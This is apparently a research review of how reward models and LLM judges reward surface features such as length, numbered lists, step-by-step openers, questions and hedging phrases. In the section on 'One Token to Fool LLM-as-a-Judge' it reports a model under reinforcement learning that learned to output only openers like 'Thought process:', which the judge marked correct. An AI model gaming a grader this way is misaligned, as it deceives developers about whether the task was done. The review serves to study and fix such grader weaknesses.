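The correction closed most of the gap between verbose and concise solutions in the three newer models where that gap was largest. In all four newer models, it changed the results for concise solutions by less than one percentage point. The small improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa fell slightly below 50% on both kinds of solution, so it had no useful signal left once the correction removed the effect of length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

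The correction made less difference in a test closer to how developers use reward models, where each model chose the best of 64 solutions to a maths problem. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. There was little length bias to remove, because solutions sampled from one model vary much less in length than the triplets do.

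Fein and colleagues built the direction by comparing short solutions with ones that spell out every step, so it probably captures some of the difference between terse and detailed reasoning. Removing it from an older model could take away deserved credit for a clear explanation as well as credit for padding.

### Lists compared with four other features

Fein and colleagues used correctness as their standard, while *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared graders with people. It tested five features common in language models' writing: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness, here meaning many general claims instead of a few specific ones. One example turns "Exercise benefits include better heart health, stronger bones, and improved mood" into a numbered list of the same three benefits.

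The researchers made 100 pairs of answers for each feature, using GPT-4o to apply the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues. The prompts for length, structure and jargon were one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The prompts for sycophancy expressed an opinion, and most of those for vagueness asked about research on language processing. Four reward models trained on the Skywork preference collection and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) scored the pairs. Three people also compared the answers in each pair and decided by majority vote. For vagueness, which required expert knowledge, the three were the researchers themselves.

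Bharadwaj and colleagues report each grader's skew, which is the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with more of the feature. They also report its miscalibration rate, the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's. A grader can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them about individual pairs.

Reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. Reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people in 20.9%. Miscalibration was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, and averaged 39.4% across the five features. The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also preferred the more agreeable answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people were evenly split.

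The length result may not reflect length alone, because GPT-4o had to make an answer longer but "change nothing else", which is hard to do without adding content. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the longer text on exercise adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol. It is also much harder to read. People who rejected the longer answers may have been objecting to the convoluted prose, which the reward models tolerated.

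Structure had the strongest skew and the lowest miscalibration. Reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. Models and people disagreed in only about 15% of pairs, or 12.6% in the comparison Bharadwaj and colleagues made before trying their remedy. Compared with human preferences, these reward models have little or no bias toward lists.

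The reward models' agreement with people could come almost entirely from a general liking for structure on both sides, so it doesn't show that the models can tell when a list is useful. If people and reward models each chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would disagree in about 19% of pairs. A grader that always chose the structured version, without reading either answer, would disagree with people in 10.5%. The reward models' actual rate of disagreement lies between these two figures.

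For the structure pairs, the first rewrite instruction was to make the answer "more structured", so the edits may have added headings or bullet points as well as numbers. The second rewrite was supposed to remove the structure, but the appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery instead. This is probably a copying error, since such a lopsided preference suggests that the layouts did differ. If GPT-4o did receive the flattery instruction, some of the comparisons were between two lists.

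### How layout gets into the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the five features in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, the list was labelled the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model trained only to predict these labels could therefore learn to score lists higher.

Both people and reward models preferred structure more strongly in the edited pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when the rest of the answer stays the same. The labels slightly favoured jargon, but in the edited pairs people mostly rejected it, while reward models chose it almost half the time. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen averaged +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. Reward models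 therefore seem to have exaggerated a weak pattern for jargon, but people share their preference for lists.

Instructions to annotators can also build in a preference for presentation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 human comparisons published by Nvidia. About a fifth of the samples concern programming. For these, annotators had to apply the standard guidelines and also consider whether the code had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed established coding styles.

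This instruction is sensible because comments explain what each part of a program is for, much as a good list of steps explains the parts of a solution. But each annotator gives one overall rating, from −3 if the first answer is much better to 3 if the second is, along with a sentence or two of justification. An ordinary reward model learns only from the ratings, so it can't distinguish helpful comments from merely plentiful ones. A preference for well-commented code might carry over to numbered steps in maths answers, since the same reward model scores both, but this is a guess.

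Filtering the ratings may strengthen the effect. Three to five people rated each sample. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most, then discarded the sample if those differed by more than two points. This removes careless ratings, but it could also favour features that everyone can see, because annotators will agree more readily on whether code has comments than on whether a reader would understand the program better.

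### Teaching a reward model to ignore a feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases with more training data. They took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, keeping the original winner as the preferred answer. They then trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure, they used 750 pairs and 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

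Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the reward models' scores on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by about 23 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

For structure, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −5.4 to +14.9 percentage points, so this rise may also be due to chance. But one would expect a rise from this method, because the new pairs always attach the list to the worse answer. This trains the reward model to penalize lists, when the aim is for it to ignore them. Adding lists to winning and losing answers equally often would be closer to that aim. Before the extra training, the reward models matched people's preference for structure. Afterwards,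 they chose the structured version about 10 percentage points less often.

That result might suit a developer who wants to measure reasoning support, but this training penalises useful lists as much as useless ones. Lamparth and colleagues also warn that correcting one feature may push models toward exploiting another.

### "Let's solve this problem step by step"

An LLM judge can mark a response correct because it opens like a worked solution, even when no solution follows. Zhao, Liu and colleagues, who report this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), discovered it when a training run went wrong. They were using reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions, with the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judging each response against a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the model had learned to write only phrases such as "Thought process:",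 which the judge kept marking correct.

They then tested ten empty responses on a range of judges. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark. The others were the openers "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each judge received the question, the reference answer and the empty response, and had to say whether the response matched the reference, so every "yes" was a false positive. The questions came from five collections, three of them mathematical.

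The false-positive rate for "Thought process:" was 0.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet on one set of general questions, but 91.1% for LLaMA3-70B on a set of olympiad-level maths problems. Averaged over all ten responses and five question sets, the rate was 6.0% for OpenAI's o1, 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 14.6% for GPT-4o, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 80.6% for LLaMA3-70B.

The blank space is a useful control because it contains no words. The next table compares it with "Let's solve this problem step by step." on GSM8K and on MATH, a collection of harder problems at high-school level.

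| Judge | GSM8K, blank | GSM8K, "step by step" | MATH, blank | MATH, "step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.0% | 90.8% | 70.0% | 86.1% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 88.5% | 86.6% | 92.4% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 53.6% | 29.0% | 42.6% |
| o1 | 17.2% | 37.3% | 8.5% | 15.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 14.8% | 6.4% | 57.7% | 44.5% |

GPT-4o and o1 accepted the opener more often than the blank on this collection and the other three, so the wording itself seems to have made them more likely to accept an answer. LLaMA3-70B and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the blank more often on both sets of problems. A preference for step-by-step wording can't explain their mistakes, since they made even more of them on the blank, which has no wording.

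Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt nearly eliminated false positives in maths. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average false-positive rate over the ten responses fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. Perhaps a judge given the question sometimes checks whether the reference answers it instead of checking the response. On NaturalReasoning, a collection of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason before deciding, and taking the majority of five verdicts, helped on some collections, but for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B it raised the rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

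Zhao and colleagues also trained judges to resist these responses. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 verdicts and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step response to each. They kept only the first sentence, which typically restates the task, and labelled it incorrect. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on the original verdicts and these new examples had an average false-positive rate of 0.1%, with a worst case of 2.9%, and it agreed with human verdicts about as well as GPT-4o did. None of the ten test responses appeared in the new examples, so the judge had learned more than a list of phrases to reject. Most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 verdicts. Training on those alone reduced the average from 12.6% to 1.1%, though the worst case was still 11.5%.

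Newer models have replaced all three commercial judges in the study, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a current judge would make the same mistake. The task was also much narrower than rating help with thinking, because each judge only had to decide whether a response matched a known answer. The study shows that judges can mistake step-by-step wording for a correct answer, but it did not test whether they mistake it for good teaching.

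### A list of steps for the pupil

A numbered list can solve the shirt problem for the pupil: "1. The sale price is 80% of the old price. 2. Divide £40 by 0.8. 3. The shirt cost £50." It can also give steps for the pupil to carry out: "1. Work out what percentage of the old price is left. 2. Write it as a decimal. 3. Use it to get from £40 back to the old price."

If either list were compared with a paragraph with the same content, the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested would probably prefer the list, and so would most people. This is an inference from their findings on structure, which came from short general questions. Other reward models may differ. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found one that strongly favours lists only in answers to how-to questions. Bharadwaj and colleagues also didn't test whether people learn more from the structured version. If people do, the preference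 might not be a bias.

The findings on length are less useful because they don't show whether longer responses generally score higher or lower. Spelling out the steps makes a response longer, which would probably raise its score from DeBERTa and lower it from AllenAI-Llama-8B.

Neither set of findings shows which of the two lists a grader would rate higher. The edits for structure were meant to change an answer's layout but not its content, and every correct solution in Fein and colleagues' triplets reached the final answer. A grader could give both lists the same bonus for numbering and still rate the first much higher because it gives the price.

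A judge that checks replies against a reference answer would be even less suitable. The reference answer here is £50, which the second list never mentions, so a judge that worked perfectly would mark that list wrong. A judge that made GPT-4o's mistake might accept "Let's solve this problem step by step."

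## Questions and invitations to reflect

A reward model trained on ordinary preferences might give a low score to a reply that only asks the pupil, "What fraction of the old price is left after 20% off?" An LLM judge instructed to reward good teaching might give the same reply a high score. Whether any bias favors or penalizes questions may therefore depend on what developers trained or instructed the grader to reward.

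The evidence on questions and invitations to reflect is weaker than the evidence on length and lists. Researchers have mostly counted questions in preference data or compared judges' labels with people's, and neither method controls for how well a response supports the person's reasoning. They also tend to group together questions that have different purposes. A clarifying question asks what the person means, while a Socratic question gets the person to work out part of the answer. "Anything else?" mainly keeps the conversation open, and a rhetorical question doesn't call for a reply.

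### Fewer follow-up questions after preference training

Early evidence that preference training discourages questions comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), which examines how people in conversation check that they have understood each other. They can signal understanding with an acknowledgement such as "I see", clear up something the other person has said with a clarification question, or ask for more about it with a follow-up question. In one English lesson, a student describes being the leader of the class, like a president or mayor, and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" At the same point in the conversation, GPT-3.5 wrote that this was great to hear and a big responsibility.

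The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three settings: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. Each time the supporter, teacher or persuader spoke, they had GPT-3.5 write its own next message based on the conversation so far. GPT-4 then sorted the human and generated messages by type.

Follow-up questions made up 27.9% of the human supporters' messages, compared with 10.8% of GPT-3.5's. The gap was also large in persuasion (8.2% and 1.7%), but it almost disappeared in the English lessons (12.0% and 11.6%). Even there, the model tended to ask at different points from the teachers. Cohen's κ was only 0.17, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Clarification questions made up only 0.6% of GPT-3.5's messages in the lessons, compared with 3.8% of the teachers', and it asked none in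 the other two settings.

To see how training affected this, Shaikh and colleagues trained the open model Mistral 7B in two stages and tested it on the emotional-support conversations. They first trained it to imitate example conversations. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset.

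The second stage reduced follow-up questions from 20.0% of messages to 16.0%, though the confidence intervals overlap, so the drop could be due to chance. Acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, and clarification questions from 0.5% to 0.9%, so preference training did not make the model less responsive in every way. But as DPO went on, its timing of all three types of message matched the human supporters' less and less. Llama models trained on preferences from people also used fewer such messages, by an average of 12.1% after DPO and 7.0% after reinforcement learning.

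UltraFeedback's labels may explain this. A simple search found questions in 18.35% of the rejected answers and 13.77% of the preferred ones. So when only one answer in a pair contained a question, that answer was preferred at most 43% of the time. (The figure is 13.77 divided by the sum of the two percentages, and it falls if some pairs have questions in both answers.) Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model based only on whether an answer contained a question would score the one with the question at least 0.29 lower.

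However, these counts don't control for other differences between answers. An answer may contain a question because the model had little to offer, and the search counted useful and rhetorical questions together. The labels could plausibly lead a reward model to penalise questions, but they don't show that one does so when answers give the same support.

It was easy to get a model to ask more questions, but this helped less than the increase in questions would suggest. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask follow-up questions, and to ask for clarification where necessary, follow-up questions rose to 42.3% of its messages, one and a half times the human supporters' rate. Its agreement with the supporters on when to ask follow-up questions rose from 0.12 to 0.26, still below the 0.36 between two people. Its new clarification questions matched the supporters' no better than chance.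 A grader that only counted questions would have scored this version of GPT-3.5 above the human supporters.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current assistants. A preference in the training data for answers over questions could still have the same effect on a newer model.

### Judging a clarifying question by the next answer

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) argue in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that the usual way of collecting preferences may put questions at a disadvantage. Annotators read a conversation and rank several possible next messages, but they never see what would have followed each one. They can judge a direct answer immediately, but the benefit of a clarifying question comes a turn later, so they may prefer a complete answer that guesses what the user meant. Macina and colleagues make much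 the same argument about rewards for tutors.

Zhang and colleagues propose waiting for the outcome. Each annotator replies to the clarifying question, reads the model's next answer, and only then chooses between asking and answering directly. If k people send the same request, the score for a clarifying question is

score = (1/k) Σᵢ EM(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the answer person i was looking for, and ŷᵢ is the answer they ended up with. EM (exact match) is 1 if the two are the same and 0 if they differ. A direct answer is scored the same way, except that everyone receives the same ŷ. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages unnecessary questions.

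Under this method, a question earns credit only if it improves the answers people get. Suppose ten people ask who won the football final, six meaning soccer and four meaning American football. Answering about soccer scores 0.6. Asking "Which kind of football?" scores 1 if the model goes on to give everyone the right answer. The reply to "Are you a big fan?" doesn't help the model work out which sport someone means, so asking it will probably score no better than answering directly, and a tie goes to the direct answer.

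Zhang and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to respond to short factual questions. Language models played the users, whose intended answers came from human annotations of real Google searches. Compared with standard labels, labels based on the later turn raised the trained models' F1 scores, which penalise both missing and wrong answers, by 4–5%. The method also made the models' decisions about when to ask 3% more accurate. Because the users were simulated, the experiments don't show how much people would mind the extra turn.

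This approach suits clarifying questions much better than Socratic ones. Everyone who asks about the shirt wants the same answer, £50, so Reply A scores 1 for giving it. The reply that asks about the fraction can score at most 1, after the pupil has responded and received the price, and Reply A wins the tie. A version for teaching would have to score how well the pupil does on a later problem, such as the coat.

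### Questions in seven collections of preferences

A larger analysis found no consistent preference for or against questions. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined seven collections of preference pairs without deciding in advance which features to look for. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. For each collection, they trained a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to describe these differences with 32 features, only about four of which apply to a typical pair. GPT-5 then read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described the feature, for example as "uses emojis".

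They then estimated how well each feature predicts which answer the annotator chose:

P(A is preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and ℓ is the difference in length. The coefficient β therefore describes how the feature relates to preference after allowing for length. Movva and colleagues convert β into a difference in win rate between answers with more of the feature and answers with less. A difference of 7 percentage points could mean win rates of 53.5% and 46.5%, which correspond to a score difference of only 0.14 under the Bradley–Terry formula.

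The next table shows the main features that involve asking questions, taken from longer lists in the paper's preprint (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025). The HH-RLHF dataset is an early collection of human preferences from Anthropic. PRISM contains conversations about contested topics such as abortion and religion, the Reddit dataset contains replies from the forum, and Tulu is a mixture of preference data.

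| Collection | Feature of the answer | Difference in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Generic closing question, such as "Anything else?" | +8 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Specific details, including targeted clarifying questions | +6 | 5% |
| HH-RLHF | No generic "tell me more" questions | +4 | 10% |
| HH-RLHF | Asks the user "why" | +4 | 8% |
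| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification instead of giving information | +3 | 9% |
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question | −5 | 27% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers immediately, without clarifying questions | −3 | 25% |
| Chatbot Arena | Clarifying questions, context or caveats before the answer | −4 | 11% |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice without asking for clarification | +31 | 19% |
| Reddit | No follow-up questions | −9 | 11% |
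| Tulu | Asks for clarification when information is missing | +4 | 11% |

In HH-RLHF, people tended to prefer direct advice to clarifying questions, but also tended to prefer answers with a generic closing question. Reply A, which gives the price and then asks "What do you think?", would fit both preferences. But people may have preferred the answers with closing questions because those answers were more complete, since "Anything else?" usually comes after a finished answer. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that all their effects are correlations, and point out that a model can learn from a correlation whether or not it is causal.

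Results from the other collections differ from those in HH-RLHF and from one another. Follow-up questions are associated with losing in PRISM and winning on Reddit. The large Reddit effect is for a combination of brevity, directness and not asking for clarification, so the absence of a question may have contributed little to it. In Chatbot Arena, answering immediately and asking first both have slightly negative effects. Only 7 of the 22 features there were statistically significant, so such small differences deserve little weight.

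The features also explain HH-RLHF poorly, recovering about 30% of a reward model's advantage over guessing, compared with 93% on Chatbot Arena. The table therefore leaves out much of what the HH-RLHF annotators cared about. Movva and colleagues also tried to remove prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, so the data should contain few problems like the shirt one.

They nevertheless see a risk in HH-RLHF. The annotators may have wanted a helpful answer wherever one was possible, but a model trained on their choices could learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty. An assistant that asks a clarifying question admits it doesn't know something, so the same training could discourage such questions even when the request is ambiguous.

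Two of the seven collections, Community Alignment and PKU-SafeRLHF, have no feature about asking the user questions. Community Alignment may lack one because a single language model wrote all four answers to each prompt, with instructions to express diverse values, and the answers differed more in topic than in style. If neither answer in a pair asks a question, the annotator's choice can't show whether they would have wanted one. A reward model trained on such pairs will still score an answer that asks a question, but the score will depend on what the model learned elsewhere.

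There is even less evidence about invitations to reflect. The closest evidence is about asking the user "why", which could get someone to explain their reasoning. The related features in Community Alignment are about whether the assistant itself reflects. Answers won more often, by 36 points, when they gave direct, practical suggestions and avoided ethical, philosophical or systemic critiques, and less often, by 25 points, when they offered cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details.

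Relevance probably explains some of this. In the same collection, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, which Movva and colleagues attribute to prompts that had nothing to do with the environment. One beginner who wanted help building a website got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even in answers to prompts where it matters. A penalty for irrelevant reflection could spread in the same way, and lower the score of a reply that invites a pupil to check whether 20% off her answer comes to £40.

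### What a Socratic question should achieve

A grader that rewards teaching needs to tell useful questions from empty ones. *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code* (Al-Hossami and Bunescu, 2025) provides a good example of how to write useful ones. Before writing each question, Al-Hossami and Bunescu decide what it should get the student to work out.

In their main example, a student has to write a function that returns the square of the average of two numbers. The student's program computes x + y / 2, and the student wrongly believes that the computer adds before it divides. With inputs of 1 and 3, the function returns 6.25 instead of 4. The tutor first asks what x + y / 2 comes to, and the student answers 2. The tutor then asks what the function returned and what number the program must have squared to get it. The number is 2.5, which contradicts the student's earlier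 answer. The tutor asks, "So, what does 1 + 3 / 2 evaluate to on line 2?" and the student realises that the division comes first.

The tutor never states the rule. Each question draws out one step of an argument, and the last step contradicts what the student believed. Al-Hossami and Bunescu expect this conflict to lead the student to find the false belief and to make the correction long-lasting. If the argument would be long, they simplify the student's program first, because a complicated chain of reasoning would be a burden. They don't try to maximize the number of questions, and a tutor can skip any the student doesn't need.

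Some research with people supports this kind of questioning. Al-Hossami and Bunescu cite work in which Socratic questioning improved learning on code comprehension exercises. Shaikh and colleagues cite a study in which people rated a model's work higher when it first clarified the task, though a higher rating doesn't mean that anyone reasoned better.

Al-Hossami and Bunescu's own results add little to this evidence, because an LLM judge assessed the generated conversations. It rated up to 98.7% of the turns valid and up to 91% of the underlying arguments correct.

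Still, planning the argument first makes the purpose of each question clear. The student might never notice the conflict between 2 and 2.5 if the tutor didn't ask what the program had squared, but would lose very little if the tutor left out a closing "Does that make sense?" A judge that could see the plan would have a clear reason to credit only the first question.

### A judge told to value teaching

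Even a judge with clear instructions about teaching can give credit for an empty question. An example comes from *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI tutors treat students differently according to gender, immigration background, first language or family income. Five language models tutored a simulated student in maths, physics and chemistry. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, judged each tutor message on five criteria, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. To check its judgments, three researchers in AI for education labelled 180 of the messages.

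Two of the criteria concern whether the tutor leaves the student something to do. A message counts as scaffolding if it sets a specific question or task that requires real thought and doesn't also give the answer. A message is actionable if it ends with something definite for the student to think through. The judge's instructions say that questions like "make sense?" earn no credit for scaffolding, and "What do you think?" shouldn't earn any either.

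The table shows agreement on all five criteria, measured by Krippendorff's α. Like Cohen's κ, α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Criterion | Among the annotators | Between judge and annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the student's mistake | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Gives away the answer | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Scaffolding | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Actionable | 0.81 | 0.79 |
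| Corrects gently | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The paper's text gives the judge's agreement as 0.94 to 1.00 on everything except scaffolding and actionability, but leaves out the 0.87 for giving away the answer. Either way, the judge agreed with the annotators least about whether the student had something to do. But the annotators found scaffolding and actionability the hardest criteria too, and the judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another. The annotators refined the criteria over four rounds of discussion of the same set of conversations, so agreement on new conversations could be lower.

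Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues report that earlier work on MRBench, a benchmark with human labels for eight aspects of tutoring, found LLM judges often unreliable on the subtler aspects of teaching.

The empty question comes from a chemistry conversation. The student has to name the phase in which water's properties are between those of a gas and a liquid, and suggests "supercritical" after two wrong guesses. The tutor replies that the full term is "supercritical fluid", explains that the two phases become indistinguishable, and asks, "Can you recall why we call it 'supercritical'?" The tutor immediately adds that it has something to do with passing a critical point on the phase diagram. The judge counted this message as both scaffolding and actionable, but the human annotators counted it as neither, because the tutor had already given the reason.

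Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues conclude that the judge responded to the question mark and the words "Can you recall", not to whether the student had any work left to do. If they are right, the judge rewarded the look of helping a student think, even though its instructions were to value teaching. But they base this explanation on one conversation, and something else may explain the judge's labels.

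The judge did register the tutor's explanation, because it also marked the message as giving away the answer. Under its instructions, a question can count as scaffolding even if it leaks the answer, but a tutor who answers their own question earns no credit. These rules conflicted here. The annotators had much the same pair of rules and withheld the credit, which suggests that the judge applied the wrong one. It could have misapplied the rules in this way without any special preference for question marks.

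The conflict between the rules can't explain why the judge also labelled the message actionable. Perhaps it did so because the student would still have to explain what a critical point is. The paper prints a reason beside each label, and the one for scaffolding is that a "Can you recall why?" question is present. But the instructions required the judge to return only the labels, so these reasons may not reflect how it chose them.

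A third disagreement concerns an earlier message in the same conversation, in which the tutor asks the student to guess the name of the state where liquid and gas merge. The judge counted this as a task for the student, but the annotators considered it low-value recall of vocabulary. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues describe this as a milder case of the same problem. Since the tutor had not yet revealed the name, the case looks more like a disagreement about how much thinking recall requires.

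One conversation also can't show how common the mistake is. An agreement of 0.79 on 180 messages corresponds to about 19 disagreements per criterion if half the messages earned credit, or about 12 if four-fifths did. This conversation contains one of the disagreements about scaffolding and two of those about actionability. In the rest, the judge may have been too strict as often as it was too lenient.

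Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues do suggest a reason to expect leniency. The judge's instructions are to decide, when in doubt, that the tutor has given away the answer, but they include no similar advice to withhold credit for scaffolding or actionability. The researchers argue that any leniency matters little in a study of fairness because it should raise all groups' scores alike. It would matter more if a developer used the labels as a reward, because a tutor could be rewarded for asking questions it had already answered.

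The criterion about giving away the answer could also work against good questions. The judge's instructions, read literally, treat a question as safe only if it has no content from the subject. A tutor would lose credit for asking "What fraction of the old price is left after 20% off?" but not for asking "What do you think?" The judge was less strict in the chemistry conversation, where it accepted a question about what happens to the boundary between liquid and gas. The annotators' guidelines are more sensible here because they allow any question that doesn't reveal the answer.

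Two further tests would help explain the judge's labels. The first would delete only the question "Can you recall why we call it 'supercritical'?" The annotators found no task in the message even with this question, so they would presumably find none without it. If the judge then stopped giving the message credit, it would have been rewarding a question that left the student nothing to do. The second test would restore the question and remove the rule that allows scaffolding to leak the answer. If the judge then stopped giving credit for scaffolding, the wording of the instructions would be a better explanation than the question.

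## Hedging phrases

Reply A would sound more modest if it began, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the shirt cost £50." If graders reward the look of careful thinking, this version should score higher. In most published tests, answers with phrases like this score lower, even when correct. But the tests mostly use bare expressions of doubt, which do little to help anyone think.

### Calibrated hedges, softeners and vagueness

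Suppose the sign in the shop says "up to 20% off". Three replies to the pupil could all sound cautious:

- Calibrated hedge: "The old price was £50 if this shirt had the full 20% off, but the sign says 'up to', so it may have been lower."
- Polite softener: "I think the shirt may have cost £50."
- Vagueness: "The shirt would have cost a bit more before the sale, depending on various factors."

The calibrated hedge could support the pupil's reasoning because it shows which fact is doubtful and why. She can look for the actual discount, or work out what the old price would be if the discount were 10%. The softener gives her nothing to check, though it might make a correction easier to accept. The vague reply contains no claim definite enough to test.

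A model's hedges are calibrated if the confidence they express matches how often the model is right. If a model wrote "I think" only when its answer had a one-in-three chance of being wrong, readers could use the phrase to decide which answers to check. But a single answer doesn't show how the model uses the phrase elsewhere, so a grader that sees only that answer can't distinguish a calibrated "I think" from a habitual one.

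Measures of hedging can also mix the three kinds. *Jagged Judges* (2026) includes a judge prompt that rates hedging from 1 to 5 and counts counterarguments, caveats and statements of uncertainty alike. A 5 means the response's position is hard to make out, but a 4 could describe a careful answer or an evasive one. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that vagueness also causes graders trouble when a response contains no hedging phrases.

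Good hedges would help readers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how much native speakers of several languages relied on answers expressing different levels of certainty, and concluded that the speakers relied on the models too much.

### Doubt added to answers of known correctness

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents EMBER, the most detailed test of judges. One part of the benchmark tests judges that mark single answers, and the other tests judges that choose between two.

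The single-answer part uses 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote to factual questions. People had already marked each answer correct or incorrect. GPT-4o then made two new versions of each, one with a certainty phrase such as "I am confident" and one with an uncertainty phrase such as "I'm not sure". Human annotators checked the edits. The judge received the question, a reference answer and one version, and marked that version correct or incorrect.

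The pairwise part has 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Each answer could be worded plainly, with certainty or with uncertainty, which gives nine combinations. The judge compared each pair twice to choose the correct answer, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers averaged the results.

The table shows the effect of adding uncertainty phrases. The single-answer columns cover GPT-4's 844 correct answers. In the pairwise columns, only the correct answer received the phrase.

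| Judge | Accepts correct answer: plain → uncertain | Verdicts changed | Picks correct answer from pair: plain → uncertain | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 47.4% | 77.0% → 46.8% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 4.2% | 88.5% → 72.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 8.8% | 77.3% → 58.0% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% → 88.5% | 4.2% | 92.9% → 86.3% | 6.8% |
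| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 19.8% | 93.3% → 88.3% | 5.6% |

Every judge accepted or chose correct answers less often when those answers expressed doubt. Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4-turbo as an exception in the single-answer part, but the columns for correct and incorrect answers seem to be swapped in their main table. The table above uses the corrected figures, which agree with the paper's separate results for its two sets of questions.

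Phrases expressing doubt made the judges reject more of the incorrect answers too. Llama-3-8B rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's incorrect answers when they were plain and 87.2% when they expressed uncertainty. It was mostly rejecting more answers overall, so its results on incorrect answers alone don't show that the phrases made it a better judge.

Certainty phrases usually count against an answer too, though less than hedges do. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 93.3% of the time when both answers in a pair were plain, and 90.9% when only the correct one had a certainty phrase. This preference for plain statements over both kinds of phrase may explain why the Skywork model in *reward-lens* penalised confident wording while Skywork models penalised doubt in other tests.

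Some of EMBER's uncertainty phrases are poor examples of hedges. Lee and colleagues took the 20 that language models use most and sampled them by frequency. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" makes up about 10% of the sample, "Seems unlikely" 7% and "I don't know" 4%. Someone who writes that an answer seems unlikely has arguably denied it, so a judge could reasonably mark the answer wrong. None of the phrases gives a reason for the doubt. EMBER is therefore good evidence about softeners and disclaimers, but weak evidence about calibrated hedges.

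The same phrases barely affected people's accuracy. Lee and colleagues gave 100 of the answers to nine annotators, three for each version. The annotators were 87.3% accurate on both the plain and the certain versions and 87.0% accurate on the uncertain ones. GPT-4o's accuracy over all 2,000 answers fell by about 10 percentage points when the answers expressed doubt. The human sample is small, but a drop of that size would probably have shown up. However, the annotators agreed with one another less on the uncertain versions (an average κ of 0.68, compared with 0.79 on the plain ones), so the phrases may have made some answers harder to mark.

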